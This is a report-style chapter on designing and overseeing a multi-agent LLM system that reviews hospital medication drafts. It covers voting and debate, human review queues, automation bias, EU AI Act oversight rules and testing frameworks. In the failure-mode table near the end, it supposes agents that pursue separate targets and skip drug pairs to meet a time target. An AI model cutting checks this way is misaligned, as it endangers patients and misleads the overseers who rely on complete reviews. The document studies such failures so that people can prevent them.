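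Agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters would have been right 99.99% of the time. The correct answer may also be in the minority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

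A system can lose further information by voting in layers. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine workers in three groups, each with a lead agent that can report either its group's verdict or its vote count. If each worker independently errs 5% of the time, a single vote among all nine is wrong in 0.003% of cases. This rises to 0.016% if the leads report only verdicts, because a two-to-one result looks the same as a unanimous one.

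### The Six Sigma Agent

Six Sigma is a manufacturing standard that permits at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) claim to meet this standard with language models that are each wrong 5% of the time. Their system divides a job into small actions and runs each one five times, using models from different companies. Software groups outputs with similar meanings, and a language model picks the best output from the largest group. If the vote is close, the system adds runs, up to 13.

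The paper presents 3.4 errors per million as the result of an evaluation on financial documents, customer support and contracts, but it gives no test-set size. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3.4 per million would take about 880,000 actions without a single error. According to an appendix, the figures follow directly from the binomial formula used above, so they appear to be theoretical. But for 13 agents the formula gives about 1.0 error per million, not 3.4, which is the Six Sigma limit.

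Patel and colleagues also report an error correlation of 0.08 between different model families and provide the formula used in the table above. With these numbers, 13 agents would make about 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the claimed rate.

They nevertheless conclude that the system could tolerate a correlation of 0.99. Their equation for this limit mistakenly gives one minus the tolerable correlation. With 13 agents, the correct limit is about 0.00005. With 11, the number in their example, the error rate would exceed the standard even if the agents' errors were independent.

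Another problem is that adding agents only after a close vote leaves larger wrong majorities unchecked. If a three-to-two vote triggers more runs, as the paper describes, the system still accepts wrong answers that win four to one or five to zero. If errors are independent, these alone would amount to 30 per million. The published pseudocode is even less strict, because it also accepts a three-to-two vote.

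The reported votes also cast doubt on the assumption of independence. If errors were independent and occurred 5% of the time, only about 2.3% of votes would be as close as three to two, but about 11% of actions triggered extra runs. Some actions may have been much harder than others, or the software may have failed to group equivalent answers. Grouping answers by meaning is risky for doses, since "2.5 mg twice a day" and "5 mg twice a day" may be similar enough to be counted as the same answer.

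Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct an error that all the agents share. Repeating an action may still help remove random slips, but the hospital should not cite a rate of 3.4 errors per million in a safety case.

### When debate removes a correct answer

A debate usually ends with a vote. The debate could help the woman on methotrexate if the other workers accepted the interactions worker's warning, but that worker could also drop the warning.

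*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) measured both possibilities in debates between copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On four sets of questions, agents with a correct minority answer gave in to a wrong majority 22.5% to 51.4% of the time. Agents with a wrong minority answer adopted a correct majority's answer 65.2% to 79.3% of the time. Debate may therefore raise average accuracy while removing the rare warnings that matter most. When agents were trained with the paper's own method to choose whose answers to consider, those with a correct minority answer gave in 12.5% to 18.3% of the time.

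Some of these changes may have had other causes, since a model can also change its answer when it reconsiders a question alone. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates the two effects by including a round in which agents reconsider without seeing one another's answers.

An agent that joins the majority may still have the information behind its first answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that the intermediate fact on which the original answer depended was still detectable in the internal activations of four models after they had given in. One small model gave in 8% of the time when it could see its earlier answer and 89% of the time when it could not. A hospital that uses debate should therefore keep each worker's first answer in view and store it where later rounds can't overwrite it.

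Debate can also make later checks useless. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that one round of debate eliminated nearly all disagreement. After that, replacing one judge's vote with the result of an execution check did not change the majority in any of 2,037 instances. For the hospital, a laboratory lookup must therefore be able to stop a wrong dose by itself instead of counting as one more vote.

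Letting a model overrule the majority does not reliably help. The same paper cites an experiment in which a model read the full debate and judged whether the minority was right. Only 42.7% of its interventions were correct, and overall accuracy fell by 1.37 percentage points.

Debate sometimes does better than voting. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), it did so when most of the agents were misinformed, because a correctly informed agent could persuade them. With only one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better and sometimes worse. Without misinformation, the two methods were indistinguishable in 16 of 18 comparisons. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites earlier work that also found no significant difference in accuracy once both methods combined the answers in the same way.

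In the medication review, the other workers lack the information to refute a reported drug interaction, so a debate would help little. If two results conflict, the orchestrator can send one specific question back to the relevant worker and leave the original results unchanged.

### ORCH and free synthesis

*ORCH* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) describes a system that merges written analyses instead of counting answers. One model divides a question into three sub-questions, for example to check a concept or eliminate options. Three models from different companies each receive the full question and one sub-question, and write an analysis of about 500 words with a provisional answer. A merging model reads all three analyses and gives the final answer, which may differ from all three provisional answers.

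The ORCH paper compared the system with its three models working alone and with a majority vote, using 300 questions from each of three tests. The tests were MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, which contain multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems.

| Test | ORCH | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 81.3% | 76.7% | 74.0% |
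| MMLU-Pro | 73.3% | 55.7% | 50.7% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 44.0% | 39.7% |

ORCH's gain over the best single model on MMLU was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.088), but the other two gains were. However, the baselines were weak because the single models answered in about a second, while ORCH took 11 to 18 seconds because its agents wrote long analyses. The school mathematics problems in GSM8K require several steps of calculation, and a model that answers immediately is likely to do badly on them. Much of the gain on GSM8K may therefore come from writing out the reasoning, which a single model could also do.

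Nechepurenko and Shuvalov similarly warn in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that an apparent benefit of orchestration may come from extra information. They gave five arrangements the same model, tools and prompt template and tested them on 100 forecasting questions. No difference between any two arrangements remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though a sample of 100 could miss a modest effect.

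An optional part of ORCH assigns the dividing and merging roles according to each model's recent accuracy, speed, cost and reliability. Assigning roles this way had no significant effect (p ≈ 0.71 on MMLU), and it requires immediate feedback on which answers were correct, which a hospital doesn't have. Having the merging model answer twice lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 75.3% to 74.0% and increased the time per question from 20 to 89 seconds.

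When an agent fails, ORCH also leaves out its output and continues with the others. The hospital should instead run the failed worker again and then escalate, as with a validator that gives no verdict.

### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

Free synthesis can preserve disagreement if one participant has the job of disagreeing. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which uses a single language model to simulate a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one challenges the leading diagnosis, one looks for cheaper alternatives and one checks the panel's output for errors. After a structured debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

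The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive tests. Each began with a few sentences about the patient, and another model revealed further findings only on request. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working alone, suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered expensive scans and reached the wrong diagnosis. The panel considered toxins available in the hospital, asked about hand sanitiser and solved the case. The researchers credit the challenger role based on cases they read themselves, which is weaker evidence than testing the panel without that role.

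MAI-DxO's accuracy was about 80%, compared with 19.9% for physicians. The 21 physicians, from the US and the UK, were all generalists, 17 of them in primary care, with a median of 12 years' experience. They attempted cases from a set of 56 without search engines, language models or other online medical sources. Outside the study, they could also have consulted colleagues or referred a patient to a specialist. Their result therefore applies to generalists working alone on cases that the journal had selected for difficulty.

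Most of the difference came from the underlying model. On all 304 cases, o3 alone scored 78.6% and the standard panel scored 81.9%, which was not a significant improvement. The panel's clearer benefit was in average test costs, which fell from $7,850 to $4,735. Running several panels independently and having another panel choose the final diagnosis raised accuracy to 85.5%, significantly better than o3 alone, at a cost of $7,184.

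None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives. A challenger that always finds another possible disease might do well on this test but cause many unnecessary investigations in an ordinary clinic. In the medication review, a challenger could look for reasons not to approve each draft, but the hospital would also have to count its false warnings.

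### Rules for the combined answer

The hospital should store each finding as a separate entry with its source, assumptions, severity and any uncertainty. The orchestrator can write a summary and propose how to resolve a conflict, but it can't delete or edit an entry. Before the draft reaches the pharmacist, a program checks that it includes every warning and groups findings that rest on the same source. This prevents the orchestrator from dropping the methotrexate warning. It could still understate the danger in the summary, so the warning's original wording has to appear beside it.

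A single severe warning should block the recommendation, however many workers approve. Only the pharmacist can remove the block, and she has to record a reason. Li and Hai's results support treating approvals and warnings unequally. The more harm a wrong approval does compared with a wrong rejection, the more approvals a system should require. In their tests, setting the threshold this way reduced the average loss on their scale from 60.25 with a simple majority to 52.50. Taking shared errors into account reduced it only slightly further, to 50.77.

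False blocks take up the pharmacist's time. If each of the four workers wrongly raises a severe warning for 2% of patients, and these mistakes are independent, about 16 patients a day will have a false block. At five minutes each, these blocks would take the pharmacist about 80 minutes a day. Pharmacists should therefore define beforehand which dangers are severe enough to block a draft. A lesser danger, such as a possible stomach upset, can appear in the draft without blocking it.

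The system must also compare the draft with the original request. Rejecting trimethoprim would protect the woman from the interaction, but the doctor asked for a safe way to treat her at home, so an answer that leaves her infection untreated is incomplete. A good draft would include what the doctor should change and what remains uncertain.

| Part of the draft | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | Can she go home today with treatment for her urinary infection? |
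| Recommendation | Do not give trimethoprim with methotrexate; the doctor needs to choose another antibiotic, and the system will review it |
| Severe warning | The combination can stop blood cell production; source: drug database, reported by the interactions worker |
| Findings in favour | The dose suits her kidneys and trimethoprim is a usual treatment; both findings rest on the same guideline |
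| Conflicting assumptions | The dosing worker assumed seven days of treatment, while the guideline passage covers three |
| Not resolved | Two scanned letters are unreadable, so her allergy history may be incomplete |

Zhu and colleagues recommend showing clinicians the votes, the reasons for dissent, changes between rounds and unresolved contradictions. The pharmacist needs the last two rows of this draft most, because another antibiotic would avoid the interaction but could still cause an allergic reaction.

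## Using human reviewers with limited time

A pharmacist who takes 8 minutes to check a draft recommendation would need almost 27 hours to check the hospital's 200 daily drafts. The hospital therefore has to decide which cases a pharmacist sees, when she sees them and what information she gets. It also needs to know how often clinicians in her position notice that a machine is wrong, because that determines how much protection her approval adds.

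### Four forms of review

| Form | In the medication review | Pharmacist time per day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | She approves every change to a prescription before it takes effect | 26.7 hours | She may approve without looking when cases pile up |
| Review of flagged cases | She sees only the drafts that a check has flagged, say 40 | 5.3 hours | Nobody sees an error that raised no flag |
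| Sampling after the fact | She examines 10 random cases the next day | 1.3 hours | The patients have already gone home |
| Live supervision | She watches the agents work and can stop them | 5 hours, at 90 seconds per patient | The agents work faster than she can read |

How much work the reviewer has depends on what counts as an action needing approval. If the agents made 40 tool calls per patient and had to ask before each one, the pharmacist would receive 8,000 requests a day. Even at five seconds each, they would take 11 hours, and she would soon be approving them without reading them. The hospital's agents cannot change a prescription themselves, so one approval per draft is enough.

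Reviewing only flagged cases saves time, but reviewers miss any problem the system doesn't flag. It would not have flagged the man's dangerous combination of colchicine and clarithromycin, because two workers agreed on a lower dose.

Sampling finds such errors slowly. Suppose a new fault causes a serious error in 1% of drafts, or two a day. A random sample of 10 cases a day has about a 50% chance of including one of these errors within a week, and by then 14 patients have gone home with such an error. The hospital can still correct some errors with a phone call the next morning. Randomly sampling unflagged cases also shows what the flags miss.

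Live supervision suits slower work, such as a conversation with a patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Mo, a chat agent from the telehealth company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, and can edit a reply or take over the conversation. In the medication review, the agents might finish in 90 seconds and leave traces of 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words. Reading them would take more than an hour and a half, so a pharmacist supervising live would rarely know when to stop the agents.

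Whichever form of review the hospital chooses, it has to test whether the review works. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, recommends assessing the risk of a use before accounting for any controls, and then validating human review as part of the workflow. The hospital therefore can't classify a wrong apixaban dose as a low risk just because a pharmacist will see the draft, and it needs evidence that she would catch the error.

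### What the pharmacist has to see, and when

If the screen shows only "Approve apixaban 2.5 mg twice a day?", the pharmacist can't judge the dose and can only decide whether to trust the system. To judge it, she needs the patient's age, weight, current dose and latest creatinine with its date. She also needs the older creatinine value, any warnings and any questions the worker agents left open. She must be able to reject the draft or ask for more information without having to justify the delay to the ward.

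A summary alone may hide the error a reviewer is looking for. In one of Vedadi and colleagues' simulated consultations, the AI system overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then gave the absence of such pain as a reason to doubt gallbladder inflammation. Because the note was internally consistent, a doctor could discover the mistake only by comparing the note with the conversation, which the review screen showed beside it.

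Approval can come too early or too late. A pharmacist who approves the orchestrator's plan has not seen the doses it will produce, and one who approves a dose in the morning has not seen the afternoon's laboratory result. If the ward has already packed the woman's tablets and explained the dose to her, stopping the draft means correcting what she has been told, and the pharmacist will feel pressure to let it pass. Review also comes too late if an agent failed to collect a fact and the patient is no longer available to answer questions.

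The best point for human review is therefore just before the first step that is hard to reverse, once all the information for the decision is available. In the hospital, this means after the automated checks but before anyone gives the proposed dose to the ward or the patient.

### How the queue grows

A pharmacist who takes 8 minutes per case can handle 7.5 cases an hour. Suppose the cases arrive at random, at an average rate of a per hour, and the time she needs varies randomly around its average. In the simplest queue model, the mean time from a case's arrival to her decision is

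T = 1 / (7.5 − a)

hours, including the review itself. The table applies this to a pharmacist who receives four genuine problems an hour plus a varying number of false alarms, each of which also takes 8 minutes.

| False alarms per hour | All cases per hour | Share of her time in use | Mean time to completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 53% | 17 minutes |
| 2 | 6 | 80% | 40 minutes |
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 2 hours |
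| 3.5 | 7.5 | 100% | No steady state |

Going from two false alarms an hour to three adds only 8 minutes of work per hour but triples the time to completion, because the reviewer can reduce a backlog only in the time left over from new cases. At seven new cases an hour, she has time for half a case more, so if five extra cases arrive together, she needs about ten hours to catch up. At 7.5 an hour, she has no spare time, and the queue never settles at an average length.

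The model is approximate. If every review took exactly 8 minutes, the waiting time would be half as long, and the total at six cases an hour would fall from 40 minutes to 24. The formula also applies to a queue that has run long enough to settle, so a shift that begins without a backlog will have shorter waits at first. But discharges tend to cluster at certain times of day, which makes waits longer than the model predicts.

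A pharmacist who reviews cases for a hospital will probably work faster when too many arrive, so the hospital may never see the queue keep growing. If 10 cases arrive an hour and none are left at the end of the day, she has spent an average of at most six minutes on each. A short queue can therefore be a sign of hurried reviews, so the hospital needs to record the time spent on each case as well as the waiting time.

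### Reducing the load

The hospital could shorten the queue by using the system only for patients who take many drugs or whose kidney function has recently changed, and leaving the rest to its usual procedure. If a third of the patients qualified, their drafts would take about nine hours a day to review.

Adding reviewers works best if they share a queue. Over an eight-hour day, 200 patients amount to 25 cases an hour, so the hospital needs at least four pharmacists. The mean time to completion would be 48 minutes if each had a separate queue, but about 16 minutes if they shared one, because no pharmacist would be idle while a case waited for a colleague. A fifth pharmacist would reduce the mean to just under 10 minutes.

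The system can also stop accepting new cases when a reviewer has too many waiting. For example, once ten cases are waiting for one pharmacist, the software could reject new ones and tell the ward doctor that they have not been reviewed, so that the doctor can follow the usual procedure. The hospital should not let drafts take effect automatically after a set waiting time, because they would then bypass the pharmacist when the pharmacist is busiest.

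The remaining option is better triage, which means sending the pharmacist more of the drafts that need her and fewer of the others. This is also a problem in mathematics, where AI systems can produce proofs faster than experts can check them. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, calculate how many items an expert has to review for each one she is looking for. If p is the share of such items, m the share of them that triage misses, and c the share of other items that it correctly removes, the number is

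1 + (1 − p)(1 − c) / (p(1 − m))

The hospital pharmacist looks for rare dangerous drafts among many sound ones, much as experts in their setting look for rare correct proofs among many wrong ones. Suppose 2% of the 200 drafts are dangerous and triage misses 5% of those. If triage removes 70% of the sound drafts, she reviews 63 drafts a day, or about 16 for each dangerous one she receives, which takes over eight hours. If it removes 90%, she reviews 23 a day, or about six for each dangerous one, which takes just over three hours. In both cases, one dangerous draft about every five days would reach a patient without her seeing it.

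Nie and colleagues' system, OSVerify, is designed to remove as many wrong proofs as possible while limiting the loss of correct ones. One model searches the whole proof and then smaller pieces of it for possible errors. A second model judges whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The system rejects a proof only if the second model confirms at least one such error.

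The table compares OSVerify with a vote among repeated judgments of the whole proof, both using gpt-oss-120b. It shows the share of wrong proofs that each method removed while losing at most 5% of the correct ones. In the last column, the second model had extra training in telling serious errors from minor or imaginary ones.

| Test | Vote | OSVerify | OSVerify with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
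| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On average, OSVerify left experts with 46% fewer wrong proofs to review than voting did, or 57% fewer with training. When the system had to keep every correct proof, the untrained version removed no wrong proofs on Putnam100, while the trained version removed 85.8%. With stronger models, OSVerify also found errors in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematical preprints it reviewed. Experts confirmed the errors, though the preprints' main conclusions held after corrections.

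These results are promising, but Nie and colleagues chose the rejection threshold using the same correct proofs on which they measured the loss, so the loss could exceed 5% on new proofs. Rejecting a correct proof also means only that a mathematician misses a discovery, whereas a hospital that clears a dangerous draft may harm a patient.

The hospital could still use the two-part design for its open-ended check of drafts. One model would suggest possible dangers, a second would judge whether each is real and serious, and only the confirmed ones would reach the pharmacist. This could reduce false alarms, but she would also need to check a sample of the dismissed dangers in case the second model was wrong.

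### Whether clinicians notice wrong advice

A case may not be safe just because a pharmacist has spent 8 minutes on it, although the calculations so far are based on that assumption. In experiments, people often accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, a tendency known as automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked on six invented cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received some with deliberate, clinically significant errors. According to the journal summary by NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the suggestions, and the physicians exposed to errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, despite their training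 and their freedom to ignore the suggestions.

A second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians were randomly assigned to also see the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a coloured traffic light and a rating averaged from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the advice (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

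The trial compared two groups that both received wrong advice, so it measured the effect of the warnings, not the harm from the errors. It also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. A similar signal might help the hospital's pharmacist, but models from different families share many errors. When they share an error, the light could be green, which might make a wrong dose more convincing.

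Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* that citations can have this effect too. They asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

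Most worryingly, physicians who began with the correct answer often gave it up when the model showed them a wrong one that they thought at least one of its sources supported. They kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they judged that no source supported the model's answer. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign sources at random, so the wrong answers with apparent support may have been more plausible. Even so, the hospital shouldn't assume that a guideline passage beside a dose will help the pharmacist reject a wrong dose. The passage may be genuine and still not apply to the patient.

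By the study's counts, the model alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer than they did by judging each one. The questions came from existing medical tests, which may favour the model, but *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several other trials in which physicians with a language model did not automatically outperform the model alone. In one of these, a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, AI assistance did improve on conventional resources. The review also describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

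Some studies are more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations. Only 12 observations met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the model's responses. Cardiologists who used the model usually noticed its fabrications, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall. However, the 6.5% figure may leave out fabrications that nobody noticed.

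The way an experiment creates errors may explain part of the difference. The two trials with invented cases used planted errors, while the pathologists saw the AI's own mistakes, which occurred in only 2.3% of observations. In an older experiment, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave readers a reason to trust the system before planting errors. Twenty-seven radiologists saw ten mammograms with correct suggestions, supposedly from an AI, and then 40 more, of which 12 had wrong suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

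The hospital can't use any of these studies to predict what share of errors its pharmacist will catch, but the range of their results matters. Suppose eight patients a day still have an error after the automated checks. If she rejects 92% of the errors, as the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did without apparent support, about one gets through every day and a half. If she rejects 35%, about five get through every day. Both rates come from physicians who already had the right answer, so a pharmacist without a firm opinion of her own might do worse.

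### Approval fatigue

A pharmacist may also become less attentive as she approves more cases, which is known as approval fatigue. The physicians in the two trials with invented cases judged six each, and those in Chanda and colleagues' study judged 16. A pharmacist at full capacity would judge 60 every eight-hour day. Short experiments can't show how carefully she would read after a month in which nearly every draft was correct.

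A pharmacist's high approval rate doesn't prove that she has stopped reading the drafts she approves. If she receives 60 drafts a day and 2% are wrong, she would approve about 59 with perfect attention and all 60 without reading any. A difference of one draft a day is hard to distinguish from chance. The same problem affects any log of people approving an agent's requests, unless somebody also knows which requests deserved approval.

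The hospital can require a little work from the pharmacist for the riskiest approvals. For blood thinners, for example, she could enter the dose she considers correct before the system shows its proposal, so that she has her own opinion to compare with the draft. This would take longer, and she would do it less carefully if the software demanded it for every drug. Rotating pharmacists and limiting the number of cases per shift would also help keep the task from becoming automatic.

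### Guardrailed AMIE

Vedadi and colleagues tested a whole workflow in which a multi-agent system prepares a case and a physician decides. The system, g-AMIE, is a guardrailed version of AMIE, Google's conversational system for medical diagnosis. It runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash and has three main agents. The first takes the patient's history in a text chat. The second screens each message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice, such as a diagnosis or a treatment. The third writes a structured note and a draft message to the patient.

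A primary care physician reviews the case later. She sees the conversation, the note and the draft message on one screen, and can edit the note and the message. She approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no diagnosis until the physician has decided, so the physician doesn't need to be present during the chat.

The study used 60 scenarios performed by actors. Each actor went through the same scenario with g-AMIE, an early-career physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians also had to withhold medical advice and write a note for review. The 20 reviewing physicians, who had a median of 12 years' experience, did not know who had conducted each consultation. Other physicians then judged the results.

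| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as judged by a language model | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
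| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The system clearly did well at preparing cases, but the evidence for the review is weaker. The reviewers accepted 56 of g-AMIE's 60 messages, but the independent physicians considered the reviewer's decision appropriate in only 30. In 26 cases they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately, and in four they thought there was too little information to send one. Edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in four cases and made it worse in 13.

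But in interviews and examples, Vedadi and colleagues found that the reviewers consistently corrected invented or misremembered facts and often added advice to seek more urgent care. The quality ratings may not have fully captured these corrections. The reviewers also had no special training for the task, and several wanted to contact the patient directly, which the software did not allow. Physicians often disagree about how to write a note, so some of the 26 cases may reflect differences in taste.

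Review took physicians about 40% less time than full text consultations had taken in an earlier study. If that saving holds in practice, a physician could handle about 1.7 times as many patients. That would be useful, but it is a small gain for a system that can hold any number of conversations at once.

Part of the remaining time went into reading. g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the human clinicians' notes and took slightly longer to review. Even a small difference can matter in a queue. If longer drafts added one minute to the pharmacist's 8, her capacity would fall from 7.5 cases an hour to 6.7. With six cases arriving an hour, the mean time to completion would rise from 40 minutes to an hour and a half. The hospital should therefore limit the length of the draft and put supporting detail behind links, but keep severe warnings in the draft itself.

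The study's main limitation is that actors performed scenarios with known answers, in a workflow unfamiliar to the clinicians. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the study to compare AI with clinicians in ordinary practice. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the work. For the hospital, the study shows that a physician can review prepared cases later and in less time, but not that her review makes a good draft safer.

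### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The company that provides such a system must enable its overseers to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor its operation and remain aware of automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that overseers must also be able to interpret the system's outputs correctly, disregard or override them, and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar mechanism.

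These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. A medication review system that needs outside assessment as a medical device would probably come under the later date.

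Article 14 requires measures that are "appropriate and proportionate". It doesn't specify how many minutes a pharmacist needs per case or what share of errors she must catch. It sets the number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, where two people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

The duty to make people aware of automation bias may also achieve little by itself, since the physicians in the 44-participant trial did worse when given wrong advice despite 20 hours of AI training. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses too much on providers to address how design and context cause the bias. A provider can build the review screen and warn about over-reliance, but the hospital decides how many cases an hour its pharmacists receive. The hospital should set an hourly limit before the system goes into use and give pharmacists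 the authority to stop new cases when they reach it.

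## Testing the system before use

The hospital's chosen workers, checks and reviewers may each do well when tested alone, but Reid and colleagues warn that agents that are safe individually are not necessarily safe together. For example, both workers in the case of the man taking colchicine and clarithromycin would have passed tests of their own briefs, but their combined recommendation was dangerous.

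*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) found that combining the best-performing components can produce a worse system for medical diagnosis. A system built this way interpreted laboratory results with 85.5% accuracy but reached the right diagnosis in only 67.7% of cases. Another multi-agent system, whose components were not selected this way, reached 77.4%. A hospital that chose the top-scoring worker agent for each role could therefore end up with a worse medication review.

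Testing the whole system is also harder. *FLARE* (2026) identifies two obstacles. Developers seldom write down in one place what each agent should do, so a tester has to piece it together from prompts, code comments and configuration files. A run can also go many different ways. If an orchestrator and four workers each took four steps, with three plausible choices at every step, there would be 3²⁰ possible runs, or about 3.5 billion. The hospital can test only a tiny fraction of them, so it has to choose its tests well.

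### From one worker to one ward

The hospital can start with tests that cannot harm anybody and involve patients only at the end.

| Test | In the medication review | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Each worker answers briefs for which pharmacists have written the correct results | Whether the orchestrator's briefs contain what the worker needs |
| Handoffs | Testers change a fact in the record and check that it reaches every worker that needs it | Whether the final recommendation is right |
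| Whole system in simulation | The system reviews past patients, using copies of the record and the drug database | How it copes with rare breakdowns |
| Injected faults | Testers corrupt a value, a brief or a tool's reply | How often such faults occur by themselves |
| Silent running | The system reviews today's patients, but the ward follows its usual procedure and does not see the drafts | Whether the pharmacist would notice a wrong draft |
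| Limited use | One ward uses the drafts, with additional checks | Whether the review still works at 200 patients a day |

Reid and colleagues recommend a similar progression, starting with simplified simulations, then moving to isolated tests under realistic conditions, a small pilot, and finally full use with monitoring. Each stage should confirm the findings of the previous one. If the interactions worker detects 98% of dangerous combinations in its component test but only 90% in complete reviews, the hospital should find out why before moving to the next stage.

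### The Gradient Institute's framework

Reid and colleagues wrote their framework for the Gradient Institute, with support from the Australian government. It covers organisations that control all their own agents and identifies six failure modes. The tests in the last column apply these failure modes to the hospital.

| Failure mode | What happens | A test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent's error passes into the others' work | Enter a wrong creatinine and follow it to the draft |
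| Communication failures | Agents misread, omit or endlessly repeat messages | Write "kidney function stable" in a brief and see whether the worker takes it to mean "normal" |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same input | Give all the agents the same difficult cases and count the errors they share |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's mistakes | Show a worker a colleague's wrong answer and see whether it changes its own |
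| Deficient theory of mind | An agent misjudges what another one knows or needs | Remove a value from a brief and see whether the worker asks for it |
| Mixed motives | Agents pursue separate targets to the detriment of the whole | Set a time target and see whether workers skip pairs of drugs |

According to the framework, centrally orchestrated systems are more exposed to the first three modes than to the others, which mostly arise when agents negotiate directly with each other.

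The main requirement is that tests be valid, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to and support the decision that depends on them. A test set containing only complete records would not be valid for a hospital where one record in ten has a gap. The number of warnings would be a poor measure of safety, since a system can raise more warnings without finding more dangers. Good scores on medical exam questions might not predict fewer dosing errors, and results from a surgical ward might not hold for elderly patients who each take nine drugs. The hospital also has to consider what would happen to patients if its tests turned out not to be valid.

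Because every method has weaknesses, Reid and colleagues want several methods to support the same conclusion. A test that everyone passes adds little evidence, as in Fukui's specification reviews, where every team scored as successful. If a language model reads the traces and labels the failures, people also have to label a sample and compare their labels with the model's. The hospital has to repeat this comparison whenever the tasks, the arrangement of agents or the models change.

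The framework is guidance based on earlier research, not an experiment, and it stops short of saying how much risk is acceptable.

### How much evidence a use requires

VITAL, the framework for drug development by Burugupalli and colleagues, links the amount of testing to the risk. It has four layers: describe the use and its risk, put basic controls in place, test the agents' behaviour, and document the evidence. The overall risk is

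R = A × M(reversibility) × M(transparency) × M(patient)

A is the agent's autonomy on a ten-level scale. The first two multipliers run from 1 to 1.5, and the patient multiplier is 3 for direct patient care. A score of at least 10 counts as high, at least 20 as very high, and above 35 as critical.

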